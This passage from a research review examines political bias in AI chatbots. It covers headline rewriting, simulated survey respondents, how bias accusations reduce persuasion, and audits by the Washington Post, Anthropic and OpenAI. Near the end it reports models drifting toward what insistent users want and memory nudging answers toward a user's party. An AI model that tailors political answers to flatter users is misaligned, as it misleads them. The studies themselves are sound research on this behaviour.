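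Neutral answers can also favour the status quo. Several of the questions were about whether to change a policy or keep it, and an answer that commits to neither gives the reader no reason to change anything. Hall accepts that this is itself a slant, and he advises companies to decide which values they won't be neutral about.

### Rewriting the news for the other side

A neutrality prompt changes both the content and the wording of a chatbot's answers. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tried to change mainly the wording. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. Conservatives had trusted these ten least out of a set of 20.

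In the first experiment, the model could only replace emotional words with milder ones. One headline called a decision by President Trump an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act and a "license" to discriminate, and the model changed these words to "criticism" and "permission". The researchers showed 176 Republicans a random mixture of original and rewritten headlines. The changes made no detectable difference to how biased or trustworthy the headlines seemed, whether they seemed to tell the whole story, or how willing participants were to consider the writer's view.

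A separate group of 100 conservatives did notice a difference when they saw both versions side by side, rating the originals 63.1 for bias on average and the rewritten versions 59.4, on a scale from 0 to 100. Comparing two texts evidently lets people detect a change they would miss when reading only one. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's participants also compared answers in pairs, whereas most people who ask a chatbot about tariffs see a single answer. Small differences between models in that study may therefore go unnoticed in everyday use.

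In the second experiment, with 176 conservatives and 172 liberals, the researchers let the model restructure whole sentences and told it to use "a conservative communication style". The headline about the Civil Rights Act became "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination". Conservatives now thought the headlines less biased and more trustworthy, and were more willing to consider the view behind them. Liberals didn't rate the new versions worse on any measure, and trusted them slightly more.

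Feroz and Kunst conclude that framing matters more than vocabulary. Their results are consistent with that, but the second set of instructions allowed deeper rewriting than the first and also asked for a style that would suit conservatives. The readers may have liked either the milder accusation or headlines written for people like them.

The rewriting may also have altered the content. In the original subheading, the White House wanted to make it easier for businesses to discriminate. In the new version, it intended to simplify hiring rules, which "could" permit discrimination. This turns an accusation into a possibility and gives the policy a respectable purpose the original hadn't mentioned. When other conservatives compared the pairs of headlines, they judged that a factual claim had changed 38% of the time, compared with 24% in the first experiment. The effects remained when the researchers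 adjusted for how similar in meaning people thought the two versions were. Even so, a liberal editor could reasonably say that the model had introduced its own slant.

The effects were also modest. Conservatives' ratings of trustworthiness rose by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Familiarity with the topic was more strongly associated with trust than the rewriting was. All ten headlines came from one liberal outlet, so liberals might react differently to rewritten Fox News headlines.

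### Simulated readers

Feroz and Kunst also asked whether a language model could predict these reactions, which would let companies test corrections without paying for surveys. For each real participant, they had o3-mini play a person with the same age, sex, race, party and attitudes to the media.

In the first experiment, the simulated Republicans rated the headlines with milder words as less biased, more trustworthy and more complete, and were more open to the writer's view. Real Republicans had shown no such change. The researchers got the same false result when they repeated the simulation with five other OpenAI models. A company that relied on simulated readers would have adopted a correction that had no effect on real Republicans.

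The simulation did better in the second experiment, but it still exaggerated. The table shows how much each group's average ratings changed when o3-mini reframed a headline. The scale for bias runs from 0 to 6 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Real conservatives | Simulated conservatives | Real liberals | Simulated liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against my side | -0.38 | -0.96 | +0.05 | -0.01 |
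| Trustworthy | +0.41 | +0.50 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Tells the whole story | +0.19 | +0.48 | +0.03 | +0.20 |
| I would consider this view | +0.32 | +0.53 | +0.10 | -0.03 |

The models were also wrong about who would respond. In all six, simulated readers with a strong attachment to their political side were more affected by the rewriting on at least some measures. Among real readers, the strength of that attachment made no difference, and people who distrusted the media responded most. Three models wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly.

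GPT-5, the newest model in the test, made the largest errors on three of the four ratings. All six models tested came from one company, and developers have since released stronger ones, so these errors may not last. But Grimmer reported a similar problem in the chatbot study, where models could write more neutral answers when told to but couldn't judge bias as the human participants did. For now, a company still needs to survey Republicans to learn how they will react to a change.

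### When people trust the less useful assistant

So far, less perceived slant has gone with more trust, but an experiment with partisan assistants suggests that treating that trust as the goal would be a mistake. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* describes randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from politically biased or unbiased versions of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

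People performed better with a partisan assistant than with a neutral one. They were also more engaged, and their own evaluations were less biased. The benefit was greater when the assistant's views opposed theirs. Yet people gave the partisan assistants too little credit and the neutral ones too much.

The researchers' explanation is that neutral systems may encourage automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without checking it. An assistant that obviously takes sides makes people warier, so they think more for themselves. If this explanation is right, people may trust a neutral assistant partly because it gives them less reason to question it.

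That doesn't make partisan chatbots a good idea in general, because in Fisher and colleagues' budget experiment, slanted chatbots influenced people who noticed the slant as much as those who didn't. The difference may be due to the tasks. People evaluating information can check an assistant's claims against what they know or can find out, but nobody can look up the right share of a budget for schools. Wariness probably helps more when people are evaluating information.

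The researchers also gave each person two assistants, one on either side of that person's views. This closed the gap between how useful people thought the help was and how useful it actually was. A product could do the same by showing a conservative and a liberal answer side by side, though users would have more to read.

Hall proposes a different use for open partisanship in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*. Chatbots would give a neutral answer by default and let users choose from a menu of ideological viewpoints. Such a menu would be more honest than a hidden slant, and no company would impose one view on everyone. But people would probably choose the viewpoint closest to their own, and the experiment found that assistants that didn't challenge participants benefited them less.

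Chatbots may already be shifting their answers slightly in that direction without users requesting it. Just before the 2026 American midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users put the same election questions to their own accounts with the memory feature on and off. Preliminary results in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) show that with memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by about a tenth of a standard deviation. This shift is very small, but if it grew, users might well trust the answers more, because they would be closer to what users already believed.

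### Trust as a measure of success

Trust still matters, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment with warnings about bias showed. But a developer can raise trust without making a chatbot more trustworthy, such as by having it hedge every answer, adapt its style to readers or agree with them. Feroz and Kunst warn that their own method could also make false headlines more acceptable.

A better test would be whether people trust a chatbot more when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers could give Democrats and Republicans questions with known answers, let them use the chatbot with and without a neutrality prompt, and record how much they trusted it and how many questions they got wrong. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured how neutral answers looked to readers, but not whether those answers made anyone better informed. If the prompt raised Republicans' trust but led people in both parties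 to accept more false claims, researchers relying on a survey of users would still count it as a success.

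## What happens to a chatbot's credibility when it is accused of favouring the other party?

A chatbot becomes less persuasive when people hear that it favours the other party. In the most direct experiment, a short warning made ChatGPT about a quarter less able to change Americans' minds, and the effect did not clearly differ between Democrats and Republicans. A notice that chatbots have biases which companies try to reduce had no detectable effect.

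Chatbots have a reputation for impartiality that they could lose. In a study by Tormala and Lu, people were more open to messages they disagreed with when told that an AI had written them (Stanford University, 2025). They thought AI was better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them. University of Florida's *Don’t Believe Everything You Read Online* summarises a similar result from Moon and Kahlor. Participants read a false political post about climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19, then a correction that cited either human scientists or AI. Party loyalty affected their ratings of the correction less when it cited AI.

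### A conversation about economics

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested how an accusation of bias affects this advantage. In December 2025 and January 2026, they showed Americans from an online panel pairs of statements on six economic topics. Each pair contained a common misconception and the consensus among academic economists. The misconceptions included the beliefs that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Of the people they first recruited, 93% held at least one of the six. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 4.

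The 2,144 people in the final sample then each discussed one of their misconceptions with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers used a model called GPT-4.1 and instructed it to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence. Before the conversation, each person saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

- Control. A waiting screen with no information.
- General notice. No system is perfectly neutral, companies use various techniques to reduce potential biases, and some limitations remain.
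- Lighter warning. ChatGPT learned from material that leans towards the other party, so its answers might be subtly biased against the participant's side.
- Strong warning. A similar message with details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each group also saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from the other party.

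The facts about Altman were true, so the same company could look left-wing or right-wing depending on which facts people saw. Because the chatbot had the same instructions in all four conditions, any difference in its persuasiveness came from what people had read about it, not from an actual slant.

### What the warnings did

Agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 points after the lighter warning and 0.86 after the strong one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. In the control group, 34.4% of people reversed their view completely, either dropping all agreement with the misconception or switching to the economists' statement, compared with 22.1% after the strong warning. The details about Altman added little, since the difference between the two warnings is well within the margin of error.

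Suggesting that the chatbot favoured the other party made it less persuasive, but it still changed many minds even after the strong warning. In *LLMs can Correct Economic Falsehoods When Perceived as Neutral*, DiGiuseppe reports the same pattern in an earlier pilot with 500 Americans.

The strong warning had a slightly larger effect on Democrats than on Republicans, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, but after either warning the parties no longer differed significantly. The effect on persuasion also didn't vary detectably with how strongly people identified with their party, how much they disliked the other one, or how much they trusted AI beforehand. With a little over 500 people in each condition, though, the researchers could have missed moderate differences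 between these groups.

The strong warning also made people less willing to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions, and less supportive of politicians using AI to learn about policy. Their trust in AI chatbots in general fell a little, so an accusation against one company may slightly harm its competitors.

### Announcing a bias with no political direction

The general notice is the closest available test of what happens when a company says it is trying to debias its chatbot. The table shows how much more strongly people agreed with the misconception after each message than people in the control group did, adjusted for topic and original view. A higher number means the chatbot was less persuasive.

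| Message | Difference from control, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General notice | +0.03 | -0.15 to +0.20 |
| Lighter warning | +0.27 | +0.10 to +0.44 |
| Strong warning | +0.34 | +0.17 to +0.51 |

The best estimate is that the notice reduced persuasion by about 2%, but the interval ranges from a reduction of about a sixth to an increase of about an eighth. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the notice did. People seem to mind a bias against their own side much more than an admission that a system is imperfect.

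This is good news for companies that want to be open about debiasing, but the notice was an easy test. It also said that models learn from diverse material and aim for balanced answers, which may have offset the admission of bias. Some participants may have skimmed it. They were later asked which bias it had mentioned, but someone who had ignored the notice could still answer correctly that it hadn't named one.

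More importantly, the notice didn't identify any particular bias or change, whereas real corrections are usually more specific. If OpenAI announced that it had reduced a left-wing slant, Republicans would learn that its earlier answers had been slanted against them, and Democrats might conclude that it was moving towards the other side. Either group could react as participants did to the partisan warnings. Researchers could test this by describing the same correction in general terms to some people, as a reduction in left-wing slant to others, and as a reduction in right-wing slant to the rest.

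The experiment also can't show whether openness protects a company against later accusations. Each participant saw only one message, so nobody read the notice and then an accusation.

### Arguing back

DiGiuseppe and Robison examined the conversations to see how people had resisted. They had another model, GPT-5 mini, compare two conversations at a time and judge which person was more argumentative and, separately, which was more dismissive. Each conversation went through about 30 comparisons per trait, and a statistical model turned the results into scores. After the strong warning, people wrote more and argued more. There was little sign that they had stopped making an effort or had dismissed the chatbot's points.

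The researchers think this fits motivated reasoning, in which people defend their side against a source they see as hostile. But someone who only wanted the truth would also question a source more closely after hearing that it was biased. Wariness may have helped people in the trials with partisan assistants. In this experiment, the chatbot always argued for the economists' consensus, so extra scepticism kept people further from that consensus. If the chatbot had sometimes argued for a falsehood, the researchers could have seen whether the warnings made people better at telling good arguments from bad ones or just harder to persuade.

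The results seem to conflict with those of Fisher and colleagues, whose participants were just as influenced by a slanted chatbot when they noticed the slant. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants read before the conversation that the chatbot was biased against their own party. The tasks also differed, since there is no expert consensus on how to divide a city's budget.

DiGiuseppe and Robison measured opinions immediately after one short conversation with one model. An accusation might have less effect on people who use ChatGPT every day, because they can weigh it against their own experience. But repeated accusations from politicians might do more damage than a single paragraph in a survey. The topics were all economic, and people may react differently when a chatbot they distrust discusses abortion or immigration as a moral question.

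### When the accusation comes from a party

The warnings in that experiment came from researchers, but in politics the accuser is often a party or its leaders. Calice, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Polarized platforms?*, used a nationally representative survey experiment to study how such accusations affect the belief that the algorithms selecting news on Facebook and Twitter are politically biased. Cues from their own party led both Democrats and Republicans to see more bias. Cues from the other party influenced Democrats but not Republicans.

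Republicans may already have had firm opinions, since their politicians had complained about social media companies for years. That would fit DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group, in which more Republicans than Democrats already thought ChatGPT was against them. Republicans may also have ignored what Democrats said on the subject.

Together, the two experiments suggest that a party's leaders could weaken a chatbot's influence by calling it biased. Their supporters would believe them and then resist what the chatbot tells them. But Calice and colleagues studied news feeds, where users can't see what an algorithm has left out, whereas anyone can read a chatbot's answer and judge it. An experiment could test the whole sequence by attributing the accusation to a named politician and then letting people talk to the chatbot.

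### Can people learn to discount party cues?

If people follow their party's accusations too readily, telling them so might help. Ferrari (2026), in *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?*, asked 798 Americans about eight policies, from a higher minimum wage to electronic filing for government agencies. For some policies, participants learned which party in Congress supported the policy and which opposed it. Some participants had first read a warning that politicians in both parties sometimes support policies that many of their own voters would reject after careful thought.

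Without the warning, hearing that Republicans supported a policy and Democrats opposed it raised support among Republican voters by 30.4 percentage points and lowered it among Democratic voters by 20.2. The warning reduced the rise among Republicans by 13.8 points. It also reduced the drop among Democrats by 6 points, but that could be due to chance. When Democrats were the party in favour, the warning had no detectable effect on either group.

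Ferrari could not explain the difference. About 85% of Democratic voters supported the policies without any cue, so their own party's support could hardly raise the figure further. That doesn't explain the Republican results. Republicans' support fell by 26 points when they heard that Democrats were in favour, and they followed this cue at least as closely after the warning. Only one of the four effects clearly weakened, and the estimate of 13.8 points is imprecise, with an interval from about 3 to 25.

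Mullinix (2018) tested a different appeal, reminding people of their civic duty. In experiments on tax and education policy, this sometimes led them to set aside party endorsements and rely more on information about the policy.

*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports experiments suggesting that the information itself may matter more than the reminder. The NOMIS Foundation adds that the effect of information varied by issue, and that some people may use it to make up their own minds while others look for new signs of which position suits their group.

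A company that explains in detail how it corrected a chatbot therefore takes a risk, because the detail can reveal which side the correction favours. The notice in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment did no measurable harm, but it was vague. Nobody seems to have tested whether a precise explanation of a politically sensitive correction gains more trust by informing people than it loses by showing them which side the correction favours.

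### Trust in auditors and regulators

People might react differently to an auditor who declares a chatbot fair, or to a regulator who orders a company to change it. No published experiment appears to test how an accusation of political bias affects trust in either. The nearest evidence comes from surveys about regulation and experiments on other kinds of audit.

Republicans' and Democrats' confidence in the US government to regulate AI has shifted with control of the White House. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share of Republicans with little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively fell from 70% in 2024, when Biden was president, to 61% in February 2026, under Trump. Among Democrats, it rose from 54% to 74%. The Next Web (2026) cites another Pew survey, from March 2025, in which 54% of Republicans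 but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. Trump had then been in office for about two months, so the change of president is a likely cause of the shift.

It may not be the only one. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people with little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. Some of the change may therefore reflect people's views of the AI industry or its relationship with the government.

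People who distrust government can still want AI to be regulated. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including about 2,000 Americans. Neither left-right ideology nor trust in government was related to whether people thought AI needed regulation. Ideology was also unrelated to whether they preferred governments or technology companies to be in charge. However, these results combine all seven countries and could hide a divide within the United States. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) points to such a divide among local policymakers. In its 2022 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were significantly less supportive than Democrats of bias audits for hiring software.

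In a Gallup survey, 72% of Americans said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, while 48% said the government should and 37% said the companies themselves should. But Democrats and Republicans may disagree about which experts are independent.

In *What effect do audits have on voter confidence*, Loffredo and Stewart ran survey experiments with 2,000 Americans on audits of election results. Who conducted the audit and how they announced the results affected people's confidence more than the number of discrepancies they found, unless the errors were exceptionally large. If people judge AI audits the same way, a company could publish an excellent result and gain little trust because of whom it hired as auditor.

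## Can a political bias audit settle whether a chatbot is biased?

A political bias audit can show how a chatbot answers certain questions under certain conditions. Whether those answers are biased depends on what counts as neutral, and people disagree about that for political as well as technical reasons. In 2026, testers found that one OpenAI model gave purely left-leaning arguments from 16% to 80% of the time, depending on the instructions and questions.

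### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, Kevin Schaul of the Washington Post published *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them*. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, the Post asked six models 30 political questions designed by researchers, with personalisation switched off, and requested 30-word answers. A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The last column of the table subtracts the right-only share from the left-only share.

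| Model | Left only | Right only | Both | Net left lean, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | 63 |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% | 47 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43 |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 7 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7 |

With 30 questions, one answer changes a share by more than three points, so the gap between Claude and Grok amounts to a single left-only answer. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to dismiss as the effect of one answer. A developer's politics also did not predict the result. Gab, a right-wing social media platform, says it built Arya on conservative principles, yet half of Arya's answers gave only the left's case.

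Grok and Gemini had the same net lean but reached it differently. Grok took one side in almost three-quarters of its answers, sometimes the left's and sometimes the right's. The Decoder reports that Grok gave only a right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matches Elon Musk's own. Gemini nearly always gave both sides. The two are equally neutral if a chatbot's slants can cancel out, but Gemini is far more neutral if each answer should be balanced. Users who ask about only one issue have good reason to want balance in each answer.

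Some questions were about ordinary American political disputes. GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, in which the government insures everyone. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Another question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that conquest could strengthen the economy. The Post therefore scored Gemini's answer as balanced, and scored answers that only opposed conquest as left-leaning.

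### Repeating the test under other conditions

A critic who thought the Post had exaggerated the slant repeated its test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then removed the restrictions step by step. The table gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Same instructions, repeated | similar | 38.0% |
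| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, and only questions that divide the parties | 15.8% | 0% |

Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to discuss abortion in 30 words, so removing the limit brings the test closer to normal use. But the limit doesn't force a model to take sides, since Gemini included both sides in nearly all its short answers. A short answer also shows which argument a model chooses when it has room for only one. The Post's figure measures that reasonably well, but it is a poor estimate of what most users read.

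The rest of the Post's system prompt instructed the model to use language that a 14-year-old could read, avoid the first person and leave "the essay" untitled. The critic suspected that the word "essay" led models to argue a single case, as school essays often do. Further trials pointed that way, but the differences were within the margin of error. Dropping these instructions is easy to defend because none of them is about politics, but doing so still doesn't reproduce what the public sees. Anthropic attaches explicit instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on Claude.ai, according to its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

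The critic's last change, a political judgment, was to keep a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed the question about conquest. Most Republicans favoured the left-leaning answer to it, so it is hard to see why a model should count as left-wing for agreeing with them. The reported percentages suggest that 19 of the 30 questions were kept, with five answers to each. If so, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers to the excluded questions about 65% of the time, and all of Claude's remaining left-only answers were to excluded questions.

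The 30% threshold is arbitrary, however, and a different one would produce a different figure. Like the readers' ratings that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected, the threshold ties neutrality to current opinion. For example, if a president persuaded a third of Republicans to support conquest, the question would return to the test.

The critic then scored the remaining answers more strictly, and much of the slant reappeared. Under the Post's rule, an answer counts as balanced if it mentions both sides, even if it treats one of them as obviously right. GPT-5.5 included arguments from both sides in 81.1% of its answers, but 72.6% of its answers showed at least some preference for the left or gave the right's case no serious consideration, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Under a third rule, which considered evidence, framing and conclusions together, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were at least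 somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5% were solidly left. Depending on the scoring rule, the headline figure for the same set of answers could be 16%, 67% or 73%.

### Would a sceptic believe the re-run?

The critic openly opposes Donald Trump, calls his claim that AI companies push radical leftism false, and accuses his movement of violating democratic norms. A conservative reader might notice that all three of the critic's changes to the test reduced the apparent slant, and that the critic chose them after seeing the Post's results. But the critic also published the code and data, and still concluded that GPT-5.5 leans left. Conservatives may give that conclusion some weight because it goes against the critic's own side.

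The critic also used two AI models as graders, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which come from the same two companies as the models under test. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the Post reporter's labels on 178 of 180 answers, and the critic agreed with all 30 of its labels in a blind check. This is good evidence that it can sort answers into left, right and both, but weaker evidence for the stricter scores, which require judging whether an answer prefers one side.

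*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) found signs that AI judges rate balanced answers as left-leaning. A sceptic might instead expect the judges to share the tested models' slant and therefore miss it. Three older AI judges scored a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning answer and a balanced one on a scale from -100 (entirely right-leaning) to 100 (entirely left-leaning). The average scores were 50.1, -62.3 and 15.5 respectively, so the judges could tell the three apart.

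Among the models that Khetan and Khetan tested, Claude scored 24.8, which looks clearly left-leaning when measured from zero but is only about 9 points from the balanced answer. Grok scored -7.8, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero but 23 points to the right of the balanced answer. Either the judges' zero is in the wrong place or the researchers' idea of balance was slightly left-wing, and more scores from the same judges couldn't show which.

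### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's audit compares how well Claude helps each political side, which avoids having to define the political centre. It uses pairs of prompts. For example, one prompt might be to write an essay in favour of more police funding, and the other to write an essay against it. AI News reports that the company used 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes.

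In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers in a pair and judges whether the first is better, the second is better or they are similarly helpful. The pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at least one half. Separate scores measure how often a model refuses a request and how much it acknowledges opposing views.

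For the first results, from 2025, eWeek's *Anthropic* lists 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 96% for Grok 4 and 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. By October the figure had reached 99% for the Claude 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the new score. It ran its own 36 pairs through two of the models, and a judge from outside Anthropic called 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. These results are consistent with 99%, but even a perfect score on 36 pairs would be consistent with a true rate of about 90%.

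A model can get a high score and still lean to one side. A score of 95% on 1,350 pairs means that the grader found about 68 unequal. If the better answer favoured the left in all 68, the model would have a small but consistent slant, but its score would be the same as if the 68 were evenly split between left and right.

The score is also weak evidence of which views Claude volunteers. A model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request, and still argue against it when someone asks whether the country should keep it. That may be why Opus 4.7 scored 95% here while its successor, Opus 4.8, gave only the left's case in 43% of its answers to the Post.

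Anthropic tested whether its choice of grader mattered by giving 250 prompts to other graders with the same instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs. Much of this agreement could be chance, because most pairs were even-handed and two graders who rated nearly every pair that way would often agree. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Together, the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 82% of pairs.

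In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic presents the AI graders' consistency as an advantage, and it does help when repeating a test. But graders who share a mistake can also be consistent, and disagreement among people may reflect the difficulty of the question.

The change of grader affected Meta's Llama 4 most. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes the gap to different ideas of even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one answer only noted that the issue was complicated instead of doing what the user had asked, or in which one side got a noticeably deeper or more persuasive answer. Claude marked both kinds as uneven. A company that used GPT-5 as its grader would therefore be more lenient toward a model that helps one side and is only polite to the other.

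### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of how a chatbot behaves with partisan users. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. In the neutral version of a question on immigration, for example, the user asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the user says the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't at the border.

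A grader, GPT-5 thinking, penalises five faults:

- Dismissing the user's viewpoint.
- Amplifying the user's political language.
- Presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- Covering only one side where several legitimate views exist.
- Refusing a political question without a good reason.

Scores run from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and OpenAI says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and the most on charged liberal ones. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

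OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses aren't about politics. If one in a hundred were, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the low rate partly reflects how rarely people ask slanted political questions, but it doesn't give a separate rate for political answers.

The main weakness is that OpenAI wrote the standard, supplied the examples and used its own model to grade the results. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group, objected that the company measured only the faults it had chosen to define. The group cited a finding by the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, that ChatGPT rated left-leaning think tanks more favourably than right-leaning ones. The example is fair because a chatbot could avoid all five faults in its tone and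 still rely mostly on one side's experts. OpenAI's test also left out web search, where a model selects its sources.

Companies can also choose which audits to mention. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, another conservative think tank, in a statement defending his company against charges of bias. The study found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less biased than most rivals. Amodei also conceded that no model is fully balanced in every reply.

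### What more data could settle

Some disagreements about method are factual. If auditors knew what people ask chatbots about politics and how they phrase it, they could build a test to match. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this point in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2023) and called on companies to publish transparency reports, because outsiders can't see real conversations. They were responding to a paper that made a model choose between four degrees of agreement with political statements. According to Willison's (2023) summary, they found that open-ended questions were far more likely to produce unbiased answers.

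Forced-choice quizzes give consistent results. *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* ("Leftists, libertarians, opponents of eugenics"; Antipov, 2026) reports that researchers gave one political quiz dozens of times to 16 leading models. Changing the wording and order of the questions made almost no difference. This answers the charge that quiz results are random, but a test can be reliable without measuring what matters. The quizzes may reveal a real tendency that rarely appears in ordinary conversations.

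Longer conversations can reveal such tendencies. Khetan and Khetan tested eight models in 20 role-playing scenarios, such as a city declaring itself a sanctuary for immigrants, that put increasing pressure on the models to take a position. On a scale from 0 to 5, the models' commitment to a position averaged 3.08 in response to direct questions and 4.47 in the scenarios. Which way they leaned barely changed between the first stage and the last.

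Chatbots can also rank differently when users press them. The company Vetto tested whether models held a steady position when users with varied political views kept pushing. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. Gemini, the most balanced model in the Post's test, came last. It may present both sides to a user whose views it doesn't know, then drift towards what an insistent user wants to hear. A buyer who looked at only one of these tests could easily draw the wrong conclusion about Gemini.

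Tests that switch personalisation off miss a smaller effect. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that ChatGPT's memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party. Its AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Almost all of the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, so an auditor who looked only for endorsements would have missed it.

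An audit's result also depends on its rule for passing. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by Forum AI, which asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Their answers about elections failed 90% of the time, a much harsher result than either company's. But an answer failed if it fell short on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. The 90% figure is therefore not a measure of political slant, though a politician could easily quote it as one.

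### Where is the middle?

An auditor can't determine what counts as neutral from usage data. The Post counted an answer as balanced if it included both sides. Anthropic looks for equal help to both sides, and OpenAI looks for answers close to its own examples of objectivity. The Stanford and Dartmouth researchers relied on the judgment of ordinary American readers. Each is a defensible standard of fairness, and a model can meet one while failing another.

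The midpoint of a political quiz depends on which statements its makers chose. A score at the midpoint may come from weighing each issue separately or from supporting moderate policies every time, which is itself a political position. The midpoint also varies between countries. The critic who repeated the Post's test noted that conservatives in most English-speaking countries accept publicly funded health care, so an answer that leans left in Ohio could be unremarkable in Britain or Canada. A company that sells one model worldwide has to favour some country's idea of the centre or adjust the model's answers to the user's location.

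In *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026), Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, responds to the Post's results by asking companies to be clear about their values. She says people should know what they are using. Disclosure would let people judge a model by the standard its makers chose, but it wouldn't help them agree on that standard.

### When experts agree and the parties don't

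The hardest questions to audit are those on which most experts agree but the parties don't. People who accept the same audit can also read it in opposite ways. Reacting to the Post's test, the commentator Matthew Yglesias said that the world's most advanced technology has progressive views and that conservatives' only response is to get mad, according to Racket News' *Humans, Unite*.

The economist Paul Krugman argues in *The Road to MechaHitler* that chatbots usually summarise informed opinion on climate and economic policy well, and that Republicans call the summaries left-wing because their party has rejected that opinion. The Decoder raises a related objection to the Post's method, arguing that some of the right-leaning positions the Post looked for conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

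Some experimental evidence supports a link between accuracy and apparent slant. In a study described in Communications of the ACM, Fulay and colleagues gave more than 13,000 political statements to three reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. The reward models scored left-leaning statements higher. The team suspected that this lean came from the opinions of the people who had supplied the training examples. But it also found a modest left lean in reward models trained only to favour true statements, and those opinions can't easily explain that lean.

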